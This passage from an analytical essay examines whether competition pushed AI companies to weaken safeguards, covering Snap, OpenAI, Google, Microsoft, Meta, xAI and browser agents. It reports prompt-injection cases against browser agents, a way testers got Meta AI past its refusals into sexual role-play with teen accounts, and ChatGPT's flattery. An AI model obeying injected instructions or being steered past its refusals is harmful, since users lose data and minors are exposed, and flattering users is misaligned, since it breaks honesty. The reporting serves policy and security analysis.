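The final decision, in May 2024, was much more favourable to Snap. Snap had submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023 that described the data in far more detail and dealt specifically with users aged 13 to 17. The ICO found that this version complied with the law, so it had no grounds to issue an enforcement notice, and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The first four versions had appeared to conclude that a high risk to teenagers remained, but Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this by mistake, and the ICO accepted the explanation.

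The assessment from before the launch may still have been inadequate. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the full decision as finding that the first four versions did not adequately address the privacy risks. Snap argued that its detailed assessments were in separate internal documents, so the formal ones may make its preparations look less thorough than they were. But Snap left a mistaken statement that teenagers face a high risk in four successive versions, which suggests that the people deciding when to launch weren't relying on the document very much.

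Only the fourth link has real support here, and that evidence concerns how well Snap assessed the risks; it doesn't show that the chatbot lacked protections. Snap told the ICO in November 2023 that it blocked answers containing certain terms, sent vetted information and self-help resources in response to some queries, and scanned the images that users shared. ChatGPT fits the first link only loosely, because OpenAI was Snap's supplier and My AI was the first generative AI in a major messaging platform in the UK. The ICO's account doesn't cover what Snap's executives thought of their competitors or whether they had sped up the launch. Two months is quick, but connecting a ready-made model to an existing app takes much less time than building one. On this evidence, carelessness explains the poor assessment at least as well as competition does.

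The case is better evidence about what regulation can do. Snap wrote four assessments in three months that the ICO considered inadequate, then wrote a good one within seven weeks of the ICO threatening to stop My AI. My AI remained available throughout, however, and the good assessment arrived almost nine months after launch. Snap initially preferred not to share the earlier versions, and the ICO had to ask for them more than once.

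### GPT-4o and the day before Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could work with text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. The lawsuits over the model allege that OpenAI chose the date to beat Google and rushed its safety tests to meet that deadline.

The rush in OpenAI's safety testing is well established. People at the company told The Washington Post that the safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. A member of that team defended the results but agreed that this wasn't the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had also carried out extensive internal and external tests.

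The motive is less certain. Google had announced the date of its conference in March, so OpenAI could have decided weeks in advance to speak a day earlier. Companies often time announcements to draw attention away from a competitor, and doing so need not shorten testing. Supporting the plaintiffs' version would require evidence that OpenAI had planned a later date and moved it up, such as a planning document or sworn testimony from the people who set the schedule.

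On 13 May OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode that could respond to a speaker's tone almost immediately, but most users at first got only the text and image features. In June OpenAI postponed the first release of the voice mode by a month, partly to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and most paying customers did not get it until September. If OpenAI was racing Google, it rushed the announcement and the familiar features more than the new voice mode. A demonstration can give a company much of the publicity of being first without exposing the public to the product.

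The hurried tests covered dangers such as helping people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to the Post, employees expected the model to pass. In August 2024 OpenAI published the results, which rated the model's overall risk as "medium", low enough for release under the company's own rules. A few more weeks of testing might not have changed the decision. The tests also didn't cover the excessive flattery of users that later led to litigation over GPT-4o, so we can learn little about that problem from how long they lasted.

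Even so, a company in a race has more reason to rush these tests than any others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition encourages companies to prevent the accidents that customers notice. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer and also a better product, so it attracts customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, because customers can't see that it has become less likely. Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that companies neglect these risks. But the report cited for GPT-4o is the same Washington Post story, so the paper gives a possible reason for the rush but no new evidence that it happened.

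For GPT-4o, the evidence is strongest for a short testing period, which supports the fourth link, although OpenAI disputes that this weakened the safeguards. Google was clearly a rival with products on the way, but the claims that OpenAI saw Google's announcement as a threat and moved the launch because of it depend mostly on the lawsuits. If those claims are true, competition explains most of the hurry. Otherwise, OpenAI simply set a date before it knew how long a new testing process would take, a common error in software projects.

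### AI Overviews: odd answers after a year of trials

On 14 May 2024, Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. The feature places an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

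Competition with OpenAI was certainly part of the background to AI Overviews. The feature grew out of Project Magi, an effort to put generative AI into search, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). But the release was not obviously rushed, because Google had offered an experimental version to volunteers for a year, starting in May 2023. There is also no sign that Google skipped a planned test or overruled a warning about this feature. The summaries failed because the software could not distinguish jokes from advice. Google also said that some of the strangest answers came from questions that hardly anyone had asked before, which could easily be absent from a trial with volunteers.

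Google quickly corrected the feature but did not withdraw it. By 30 May it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums. Soon afterwards Liz Reid, the head of search, told staff that Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. She said the company would take thoughtful risks, test extensively and respond quickly when something went wrong.

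Google's position had changed since December 2022, when its leaders gave the risk of wrong answers as a reason not to release a chatbot to the public. Reid later testified that people who used AI Overviews searched more and were more satisfied, and that American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the feature was introduced. Those figures suggest that the embarrassment did Google little harm, though they don't measure how often the summaries were wrong. For AI Overviews, the first two links are reasonably well documented, but the third and fourth are not. Competition probably made Google more willing to tolerate mistakes, but the mistakes themselves look like ordinary errors.

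### Recall: a delay before release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. It took a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so the user could later search for anything they had seen. The pictures stayed on the computer, which Microsoft presented as a privacy protection.

Security researchers soon got hold of an early version and found that Recall kept the text from those pictures in a database that other software could read. Malware on the computer could therefore copy months of messages, bank details and passwords at once. One researcher published a simple program that did this. On 7 June Microsoft said it would keep Recall off unless the user turned it on, require users to prove their identity to open it, and encrypt the database more securely. On 13 June, five days before the new computers went on sale, Microsoft postponed the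 general release. Volunteers in its Windows testing programme got Recall that November, and other users got it in April 2025.

Microsoft originally planned to release Recall without first giving it to the volunteers who usually try new Windows features before everyone else. Skipping this step meets the definition of corner-cutting. It is especially hard to defend because Nadella had told employees earlier in May to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

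The fourth link is therefore well supported, but the first is almost entirely missing. Recall resembled an app from a small startup, but none of Microsoft's large competitors had released a close equivalent. Microsoft wanted a striking feature to sell a new kind of computer and may have kept Recall secret to make a bigger impression. That would explain the lack of a public test even if Microsoft feared no rival. Outside reviewers found the mistake in the database's design within weeks of the announcement, so an earlier outside review would probably have caught it.

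The researchers could demonstrate the fault to anyone with a computer, and buyers had an obvious reason to care about it. Trout expects markets to correct this kind of problem. The ten-month delay was also easier for Microsoft to bear than a longer wait to release Bard would have been for Google, because customers who wanted a feature like Recall had no major competitor to go to.

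## 2023 to 2026: companion chatbots and protections for minors

People could already use several chatbots as friends or romantic partners when Meta released its own chatbot characters in September 2023. Companion chatbots are older than ChatGPT; Luka released one, Replika, in 2017. Two engineers founded Character.AI after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. It opened to the public in September 2022 and let people design characters for others to talk to.

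Safeguards can turn users against a companion chatbot, as happened with Replika. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risks to minors. Luka then removed erotic role-play from the chatbot. Many users were distraught, and the next month Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. The company was responding to its own customers rather than to a rival's launch.

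On 27 February 2023, a few hours after Snap announced My AI, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was setting up a product group for generative AI and would develop "AI personas" (Fortune, 2023). Meta could hardly have planned a product group in a few hours, so Snap's news probably didn't cause the announcement. By August, details of the personas had leaked. Fortune (2023) found them very similar to My AI but noted that Zuckerberg had been interested in chatbots for years.

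Meta launched the characters on 27 September 2023, with celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner. Oreskovic (2023) covered the launch under the headline "Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta's plan to catch up on AI". On the same day, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering the effects on young people. He asked whether Meta had studied how chatbots affect younger users emotionally. Meta never answered that question, according to his second letter (Markey, 2025). By then, 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot, according to a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Elon Musk's company xAI had added companions to its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025.

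### How Meta loosened its rules

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation with its chatbots. These limits suited a company with teenage users and nervous advertisers. Meanwhile, startups were releasing many companion apps that would produce sexual images and dialogue on request.

In August 2023, participants at Defcon, a hacker conference, competed to make companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, the team loosened the rules in response and made an exception to the ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Meta went ahead despite staff warnings that adults would be able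 to talk to sexualized characters posing as minors, and that minors would find bots willing to play out sexual fantasies with them.

If this account is right, Meta cut corners, because the new rules were weaker than both its earlier practice and what its staff wanted. The case is also unusual because Meta removed a safeguard that it already had and that had just done well in a public test, so saving time can't have been the reason. Google and Twitter, by contrast, released products before their staff thought they were ready.

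The Journal also tested the bots in hundreds of conversations, beginning in January 2025. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first, but testers could regularly overcome this by asking it to return to the previous scene. Meta called the tests manipulative and said that hardly anyone used its products this way.

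Deliberate tests can't show how common such conversations were. But before journalists found the fault, a Meta employee had warned in an internal note that the AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even for someone who said they were 13. People familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main use of the personas, so the fault arose in a common kind of use.

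Safety staff asked the company to stop the bots from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from bots capable of sexual role-play. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to limit companionship bots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives joined the effort, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from bots that other users had created. Meta's own assistant remained open to teenagers. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

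Meta changed its products after the Journal shared its findings, as Fortune (2025) also reported. It made a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing with teen accounts, and it sharply limited explicit audio in celebrities' voices.

### The documents from New Mexico

Internal Meta messages that became public in January 2026 support parts of the Journal's account. New Mexico's lawyers obtained them from Meta as evidence in a lawsuit the state filed in December 2023, which accused the company of failing to protect children on its platforms. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, describes the lawyers' filing.

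In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating and marketing underage romantic characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors".

An employee reported in February that Zuckerberg agreed with them on this point and thought that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance, and that at least younger teenagers should not have explicit conversations with the bots. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted the rules overall to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex, and he thought Meta should frame its position around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

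In March two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that the safety side had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision". They also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. In an email he asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" and predicted a backlash.

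Meta replied that New Mexico was "cherry-picking documents" and pointed out that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. This is a fair objection to any claim that he was indifferent to minors. Zuckerberg also wrote none of the cited messages. In the one about parental controls, an employee reports what other managers said he had decided. The message could therefore be wrong about him, but it is good evidence that staff asked for the controls and that managers refused.

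A year after Zuckerberg supposedly gave the instructions Meta cites in its defence, the Journal's testers could still do both things he had ruled out. The published messages don't show whether Meta's product teams failed to carry out the instructions or someone changed them.

### Fear of missing out, free expression or engagement

The best-known evidence about Zuckerberg's motive is a remark from the autumn of 2024, when, according to the Journal, he scolded managers for moving too slowly to make the bots humanlike. He asked why the bots couldn't draw on users' profiles, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with his remarks.

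An employee can be familiar with a remark without having heard it, and no recording or transcript has become public. Attorneys general from 28 states quoted the remark in a May 2025 letter to Meta (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025), but they took it from the Journal, so the letter isn't independent confirmation.

There is independent evidence that Zuckerberg regretted missing TikTok. He had already admitted it in the 2022 interview that Mellor covered. PetaPixel's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Underestimated TikTok in Leaked Recording* (2025) describes a January 2025 recording in which he told staff that Meta had been slow because "we didn’t think TikTok was social". He was answering an employee who had asked whether Meta's focus on AI might make it miss the next trend in social media, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta Didn’t See TikTok as ‘Social’ Enough to Compete With* (2025). So even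 inside Meta, the memory of TikTok could be used to argue against concentrating on AI as well as for it.

Zuckerberg has also explained why he feared being late. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes him saying that companies might be overspending on AI by billions, but that this was rational because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for 10 to 15 years. Knickerbocker similarly explained companies' copying of rivals' foreign investments as insurance. But Zuckerberg was talking about spending, where Meta's shareholders bear the losses, whereas the harm from a weak safeguard falls on other people.

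Zuckerberg made the remark about Snapchat and TikTok roughly a year after Meta loosened its rules and more than six months after the disputes over parental controls, so it is direct evidence only about the demands he made in late 2024. The strongest sign that rivalry influenced the earlier decisions is that Meta's leaders treated being safer and duller than competitors as a problem after the Defcon contest, though that account also comes from unnamed sources.

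The summary of the February 2024 meeting supports a different explanation, that Zuckerberg was acting on his own beliefs. According to the summary, he appealed to choice and non-censorship, and Reuters' account of it mentions no rival. He had publicly defended free expression long before, for instance in a 2019 speech at Georgetown University. Meta also went further than most of its large competitors, since the Journal called it "unique among its top peers" in offering romantic role-play.

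But a belief in free choice doesn't explain some of these decisions well. Zuckerberg reportedly refused to let parents turn chatbots off, which would have given families more choice. Meta also continued to ban most nudity on Facebook and Instagram, so he was not against all rules on sexual content. The summary describes how he wanted Meta to frame its position, which may differ from his reason for holding it.

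Meta was unusually permissive compared with large companies such as Google, but rivalry could still have influenced it, because its closest competitors in this market were not necessarily large. It was catching up with startups such as Character.AI and the sexual companion apps, which already offered much of what Meta began to allow.

A desire for engagement may explain more than either. The Journal's sources said that Meta loosened the guardrails to make the bots "as engaging as possible". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to put children's safety ahead of "engagement, advertising revenue, and profit". The statement didn't mention competitors, but that is only weak evidence against competition as a motive, because the state didn't need to prove such a motive to win its case.

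Engagement and rivalry are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose that strict rules make a chatbot too dull for 20 of every 100 teenagers who try it. If Meta had no competitors, most of those 20 would probably go back to scrolling through Instagram, where Meta could show them advertisements. If they can switch to Character.AI, Meta may lose their time altogether. The same safeguard therefore costs Meta more advertising revenue when it has a rival, even if no executive worries about missing a platform shift.

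The evidence for the fourth link is strong in Meta's case, because staff asked for specific protections and managers refused. There is decent evidence that rivals had similar products and that Zuckerberg saw companions as the next big change in social media. There is weaker evidence that fear of those rivals caused the weak protections. That fear probably explains why he pressed so impatiently for humanlike bots. But a wish to keep teenage users, which Meta would have had regardless of those rivals, more easily explains the refusal of parental controls.

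### How the restrictions spread

In August 2025 Reuters published excerpts from Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but barred it from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules also permitted false medical information and help with racist arguments.

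Meta said that the passages about children were errors and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Horwitz, who wrote the Reuters story, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Errors are possible in such a long document, but several departments would have had to miss these passages. Otherwise, they noticed the passages and accepted them.

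Attorneys general from 42 states and two territories then wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta, threatening to use all their powers to protect children, according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Meta and five other companies over their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Meta announced parental controls a month later, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*.

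| Date | Company | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Parental controls |
| April 2025 | Meta | No sexual role-play between Meta AI and teen accounts |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls for ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | Meta | Parental controls announced for AI characters |
| Autumn 2025 | Character.AI | Ban on minors' open-ended chats |
| January 2026 | Meta | Teen access to AI characters paused |

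The companies' parental controls were similar. OpenAI let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off the chatbot's memory and set hours when ChatGPT wouldn't work, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*. Character.AI sent parents a weekly summary of which bots their child talked to, without transcripts. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised that parents would get some insight into how their teenagers used AI and be able to switch off one-on-one chats with Meta's characters. Meta's managers had reportedly refused much the same switch in early 2024.

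Safeguards can therefore spread from company to company much as features do, but these companies also faced lawsuits and government investigations. Several families had sued Character.AI, among them the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with one of its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to The American Bazaar. The FTC and the attorneys general were questioning several companies at once, and a company loses less by adding protections when its competitors all face the same threat.

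Meta announced its pause on 23 January 2026. It applied to users who had given a teenager's birthday and to those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers, according to Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). Meta said the pause would last until a version with parental controls was ready. The company was due in court shortly afterward in Los Angeles and New Mexico over harm to children, so it may have had more than one reason for the pause. Character.AI had already banned minors from open-ended chats by then, and Meta had less reason to worry that teenagers would move there.

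Teenagers could still use Meta AI during the pause (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Before Meta restricted it, this assistant had engaged in sexual role-play with The Wall Street Journal's test accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had promised to apply PG-13 film standards to teenagers' AI chats, and that children's advocacy groups were sceptical.

### What the New Mexico court ordered

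In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the risks Facebook and Instagram posed to young people. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $5,000 for each. The verdict concerned the platforms more broadly and was not a ruling on chatbots.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the case on 6 August without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health problems. He also ordered it to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized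 interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

Biedscheid was unconvinced by Meta's argument that people were not using the chatbots as intended, because he considered such misuse entirely foreseeable. He noted that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers evade its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they also misused its chatbots. This undermines the defence of honest misjudgement, at least for a company with Meta's experience of teenagers.

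The New Mexico judge agreed that autoplay and endless scrolling encourage harmful use, but he refused to restrict them, partly because competitors outside his jurisdiction could have kept them and left Meta at a disadvantage. He also expected that strict age checks on Meta alone would send young users to other platforms. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes a psychologist who was disappointed because she thinks autoplay and endless scrolling contribute a lot to problematic use. The judge's concern matches a company's worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, where it keeps its safeguards while its rival cuts them.

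He did not apply that reasoning to romantic chatbots, and he did not say why. But Meta had been unusual among large companies in offering romantic role-play, so a ban would bring it closer to most of them. A court can more easily remove a dangerous feature before the whole industry has copied it.

The order covers only users in New Mexico and lasts five years, and Meta plans to appeal, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that he had hoped Meta's later settlement with 51 other attorneys general would match the order, including its direct ban on romantic chatbots for minors.

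### Grok and the appeal of fewer rules

xAI treated loose rules as an attraction from the beginning. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. The companions it added in July 2025 included Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's image tools to undress women and children in photographs, and regulators in several countries began investigations. xAI then restricted the tools.

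Former employees told The Washington Post that xAI had cut safeguards on sexual content to make Grok more popular. If they are right, xAI had an obvious competitive reason, since Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT. Stafford and colleagues' model of a race suggests that a competitor that is behind but still has a chance may be especially tempted to do this.

Yet xAI offered something that OpenAI and Google refused to offer, rather than copying a feature they had released. That is closer to looking for a gap in the market than to fear of missing out. Musk had also criticized other companies' chatbots as too restrictive before Grok existed. Both his beliefs and his commercial interests favored fewer restrictions, and the employees' accounts can't separate the two motives. The accounts are better evidence that safeguards weakened than that a particular rival caused it.

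### ChatGPT's flattery and OpenAI's growth target

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was less deliberate. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model whose safety tests it had rushed a year earlier. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Flattery is especially dangerous in a chatbot that people treat as a friend, because it can encourage delusions or plans for self-harm.

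OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. It had no launch test for flattery. It had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened an existing check on flattery.

OpenAI overruled a warning that was much vaguer than the one Meta's staff gave. A manager couldn't tell from "slightly off" that somebody could get hurt. The training method also suggests a cause other than competition. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so any company that trains a model on their approval will get some flattery. The quick withdrawal counts against the idea that OpenAI would accept any risk to keep users.

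Competition is easier to document six months later. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

The growth target came too late to have caused the chatbot's flattery in April. It does give OpenAI a reason to make the chatbot warmer again, because a safeguard that makes conversations less pleasant also makes the target harder to reach. But OpenAI would have cut corners only if it weakened a particular protection to meet the target, and the Times' account doesn't establish that it did.

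## 2025 to 2026: browsers, agents and video generators spread across companies

A flattering chatbot does harm only if somebody acts on what it writes, but AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as filling in forms or ordering groceries. AI companies began releasing agents to the public in 2025. Many work inside a web browser, where they can use the email, shopping and bank accounts the user is already logged in to.

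Perplexity, a startup known for its AI search engine, released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. Over the next seven months, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released similar products. Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of AI-generated video within a week of each other.

| Release | Date | Lag | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser agents** | | | |
| Perplexity Comet | 9 July 2025 | – | Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list |
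| Microsoft Copilot Mode in Edge | 28 July 2025 | 19 days | Edge users who turned it on |
| Anthropic Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 48 days | 1,000 subscribers |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | 104 days | Mac users; agent for paying customers only |
| Microsoft Copilot Actions in Edge | 23 October 2025 | 106 days | Limited US preview |
| Google Chrome auto browse | 28 January 2026 | 203 days | Paying US subscribers |
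| **AI video feeds** | | | |
| Meta Vibes | 25 September 2025 | – | Users of the Meta AI app |
| OpenAI Sora app | 30 September 2025 | 5 days | Invited iPhone users in the US and Canada |

The browser lags are measured from Comet's launch, although The Browser Company had launched an AI browser called Dia a month earlier, according to TeckNexus' *Perplexity Launches Comet*. Microsoft appears twice because its July version could open and compare pages but couldn't yet make bookings.

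### Copying or parallel development

Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) said in July that Copilot would soon book reservations and run errands, so OpenAI's Atlas, released in October, didn't give Microsoft the idea. Maginative's *Microsoft Launches Near-Identical Browser Days After OpenAI's Atlas* treats the two-day gap between the launches as suspicious. Atlas could have shifted Microsoft's release by a few days, but nothing public shows that it did.

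OpenAI didn't get the idea from Comet either. In 2024 it hired Darin Fisher, an engineer who had worked on Chrome (Willison, 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). AdTech Today's *Perplexity Launches Comet, A Web Browser Powered By AI* reported that OpenAI was only weeks away from releasing its own browser when Comet came out. Atlas came out 15 weeks after Comet. If the report was right, OpenAI took longer than expected after its rival launched, whereas fear of missing out would have led it to hurry. The report also makes it possible that Perplexity hurried to launch before OpenAI, but no earlier schedule for Comet has come out.

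The companies had also reached the same technical point. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google both had agents that could operate a browser, but they kept those agents out of the browser on the user's own computer (Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*). Moving the agent into that browser, where the user was logged in to accounts, was an obvious next step, and several firms could take it at about the same time without watching each other.

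Executives thought the browser was worth competing for. Sam Altman called AI a "rare once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink the browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Chrome had about two thirds of the market, but *AI startups believe Google's Chrome is vulnerable to a new wave* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that experts thought Google's slowness with AI had left an opening for rivals. A browser holds a person's passwords, bookmarks and history, so its maker has a good chance of keeping that person as a user. Comet and Atlas both offered to import users' data from their old browser, which removed much of the work of leaving Chrome.

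That is good evidence that companies believed in a platform shift. Only one company's launch announcement, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, gives rivals' agents as a reason to hurry. It says that browser agents "are already emerging, making this work especially urgent". But the urgent work was on safety, and Anthropic began with a trial of 1,000 people.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads text from the user and from the pages it visits. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the agent will follow them as if the user had written them. OpenAI demonstrated the danger with an agent that was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

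Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, considers vulnerability to prompt injection a basic property of today's language models, which can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Ordinary security patches can block particular attacks but not all prompt injection.

Most of the developers acknowledged when they released their products that they were still vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic said it had vulnerabilities to fix before it could offer Claude for Chrome to everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack", and that an attack could steal data from sites where the user was logged in. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) added that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google's security team called it an open challenge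 before Chrome's agent became generally available. Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) announced Copilot Actions without mentioning prompt injection, though Microsoft's support page for the feature warns about hidden instructions.

Unlike Facebook with live video, these companies can't say they hadn't grasped the danger. More review couldn't have removed the flaw, just as it couldn't have removed Bard's false answers, but each company could choose how many people to expose to it and how much the agent could do without the user's approval.

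Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had published research warning that all AI browsers are open to such attacks. This risk is correlated across products because they all run on language models, not because companies copied each other. The products would have shared the weakness even if each company had worked in isolation. Competition may have increased the number of people using AI browsers, though.

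### Safeguards at launch and afterwards

Some of the companies published a system card, in which a developer describes a product's risks and how it tested for them. Others published test results in a blog post or published nothing.

| Product | Safeguards at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Outside security audit, unpublished until 2026 | Visible record of the agent's actions; choice of when it may browse |
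| Claude for Chrome | Published attack tests; blocked sites; confirmation before risky actions | Better detection of attacks; automatic checks in place of most confirmations |
| Atlas | No access to saved passwords; logged-out mode; parental controls | Model trained against newly found attacks |
| Sora app | System card; consent rules for likenesses; watermarks | Tighter controls on likenesses |

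Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch, though critics could not see this work at the time. Trail of Bits showed in April 2025 that a malicious page could get Comet's assistant to hand over a user's private email. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

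Perplexity hadn't fixed every flaw of this general kind. On 25 July, 16 days after the launch, Brave reported another. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, later described it publicly. According to a timeline on ToolsLib, Perplexity issued an incomplete fix within two days, and Brave still found problems when it disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 August. Brave was building its own agent and stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment, but Perplexity's attempts to fix the flaw suggest that it was real.

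At that time Comet was still in limited release. PPC Land reports that Perplexity made it free to everyone on 2 October, six weeks after Brave's disclosure. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* dates the extra controls in the table to November, so anyone could download the browser for about a month before the controls existed. Perplexity could have waited for them, but it said that demand was outrunning its invitations. That reason is unrelated to OpenAI, and no message or staff account links the decision to a rival.

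Atlas is a more interesting case for the fourth link in the chain. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's agent ran in an isolated browser on OpenAI's computers, a precaution Beebom attributes to the danger of hidden instructions. In October, OpenAI used Atlas to put an agent in the user's own browser, as Perplexity had already done. This gave up some of the isolation OpenAI had used that summer.

But OpenAI added other limits. The agent couldn't download files, run code or read saved passwords, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. It would pause on sensitive sites, such as banks', to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI also said its testers had spent thousands of hours trying to attack the agent. It is hard to tell from outside whether the safeguards as a whole were weaker than the old ones. OpenAI had been working towards a browser since 2024, so the change can be explained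 without Comet.

OpenAI may even have benefited from releasing its browser later. Sahib, who runs security at Brave, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations for Atlas. Sahib is claiming some credit, but Atlas did include a logged-out mode and confirmation before many important actions, which resemble what Brave had asked for after finding the flaw in Comet.

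### How much a trial bought Anthropic

Anthropic was the only one of the five companies to give an attack success rate when it announced its agent. It ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

The programmer Simon Willison, whose post dates the trial to 26 August, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" (Willison). The risk from repeated attacks supports his view. If a person's agent met ten such attacks, each with an independent 11.2% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.888<sup>10</sup>, or about 70%. Without the protections it would be 93%. Most people won't meet ten deliberate attacks, and Anthropic ran the tests in a mode it didn't recommend, in which the agent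 acts mostly on its own. Still, halving the success rate of a single attack does little to protect someone who is attacked repeatedly.

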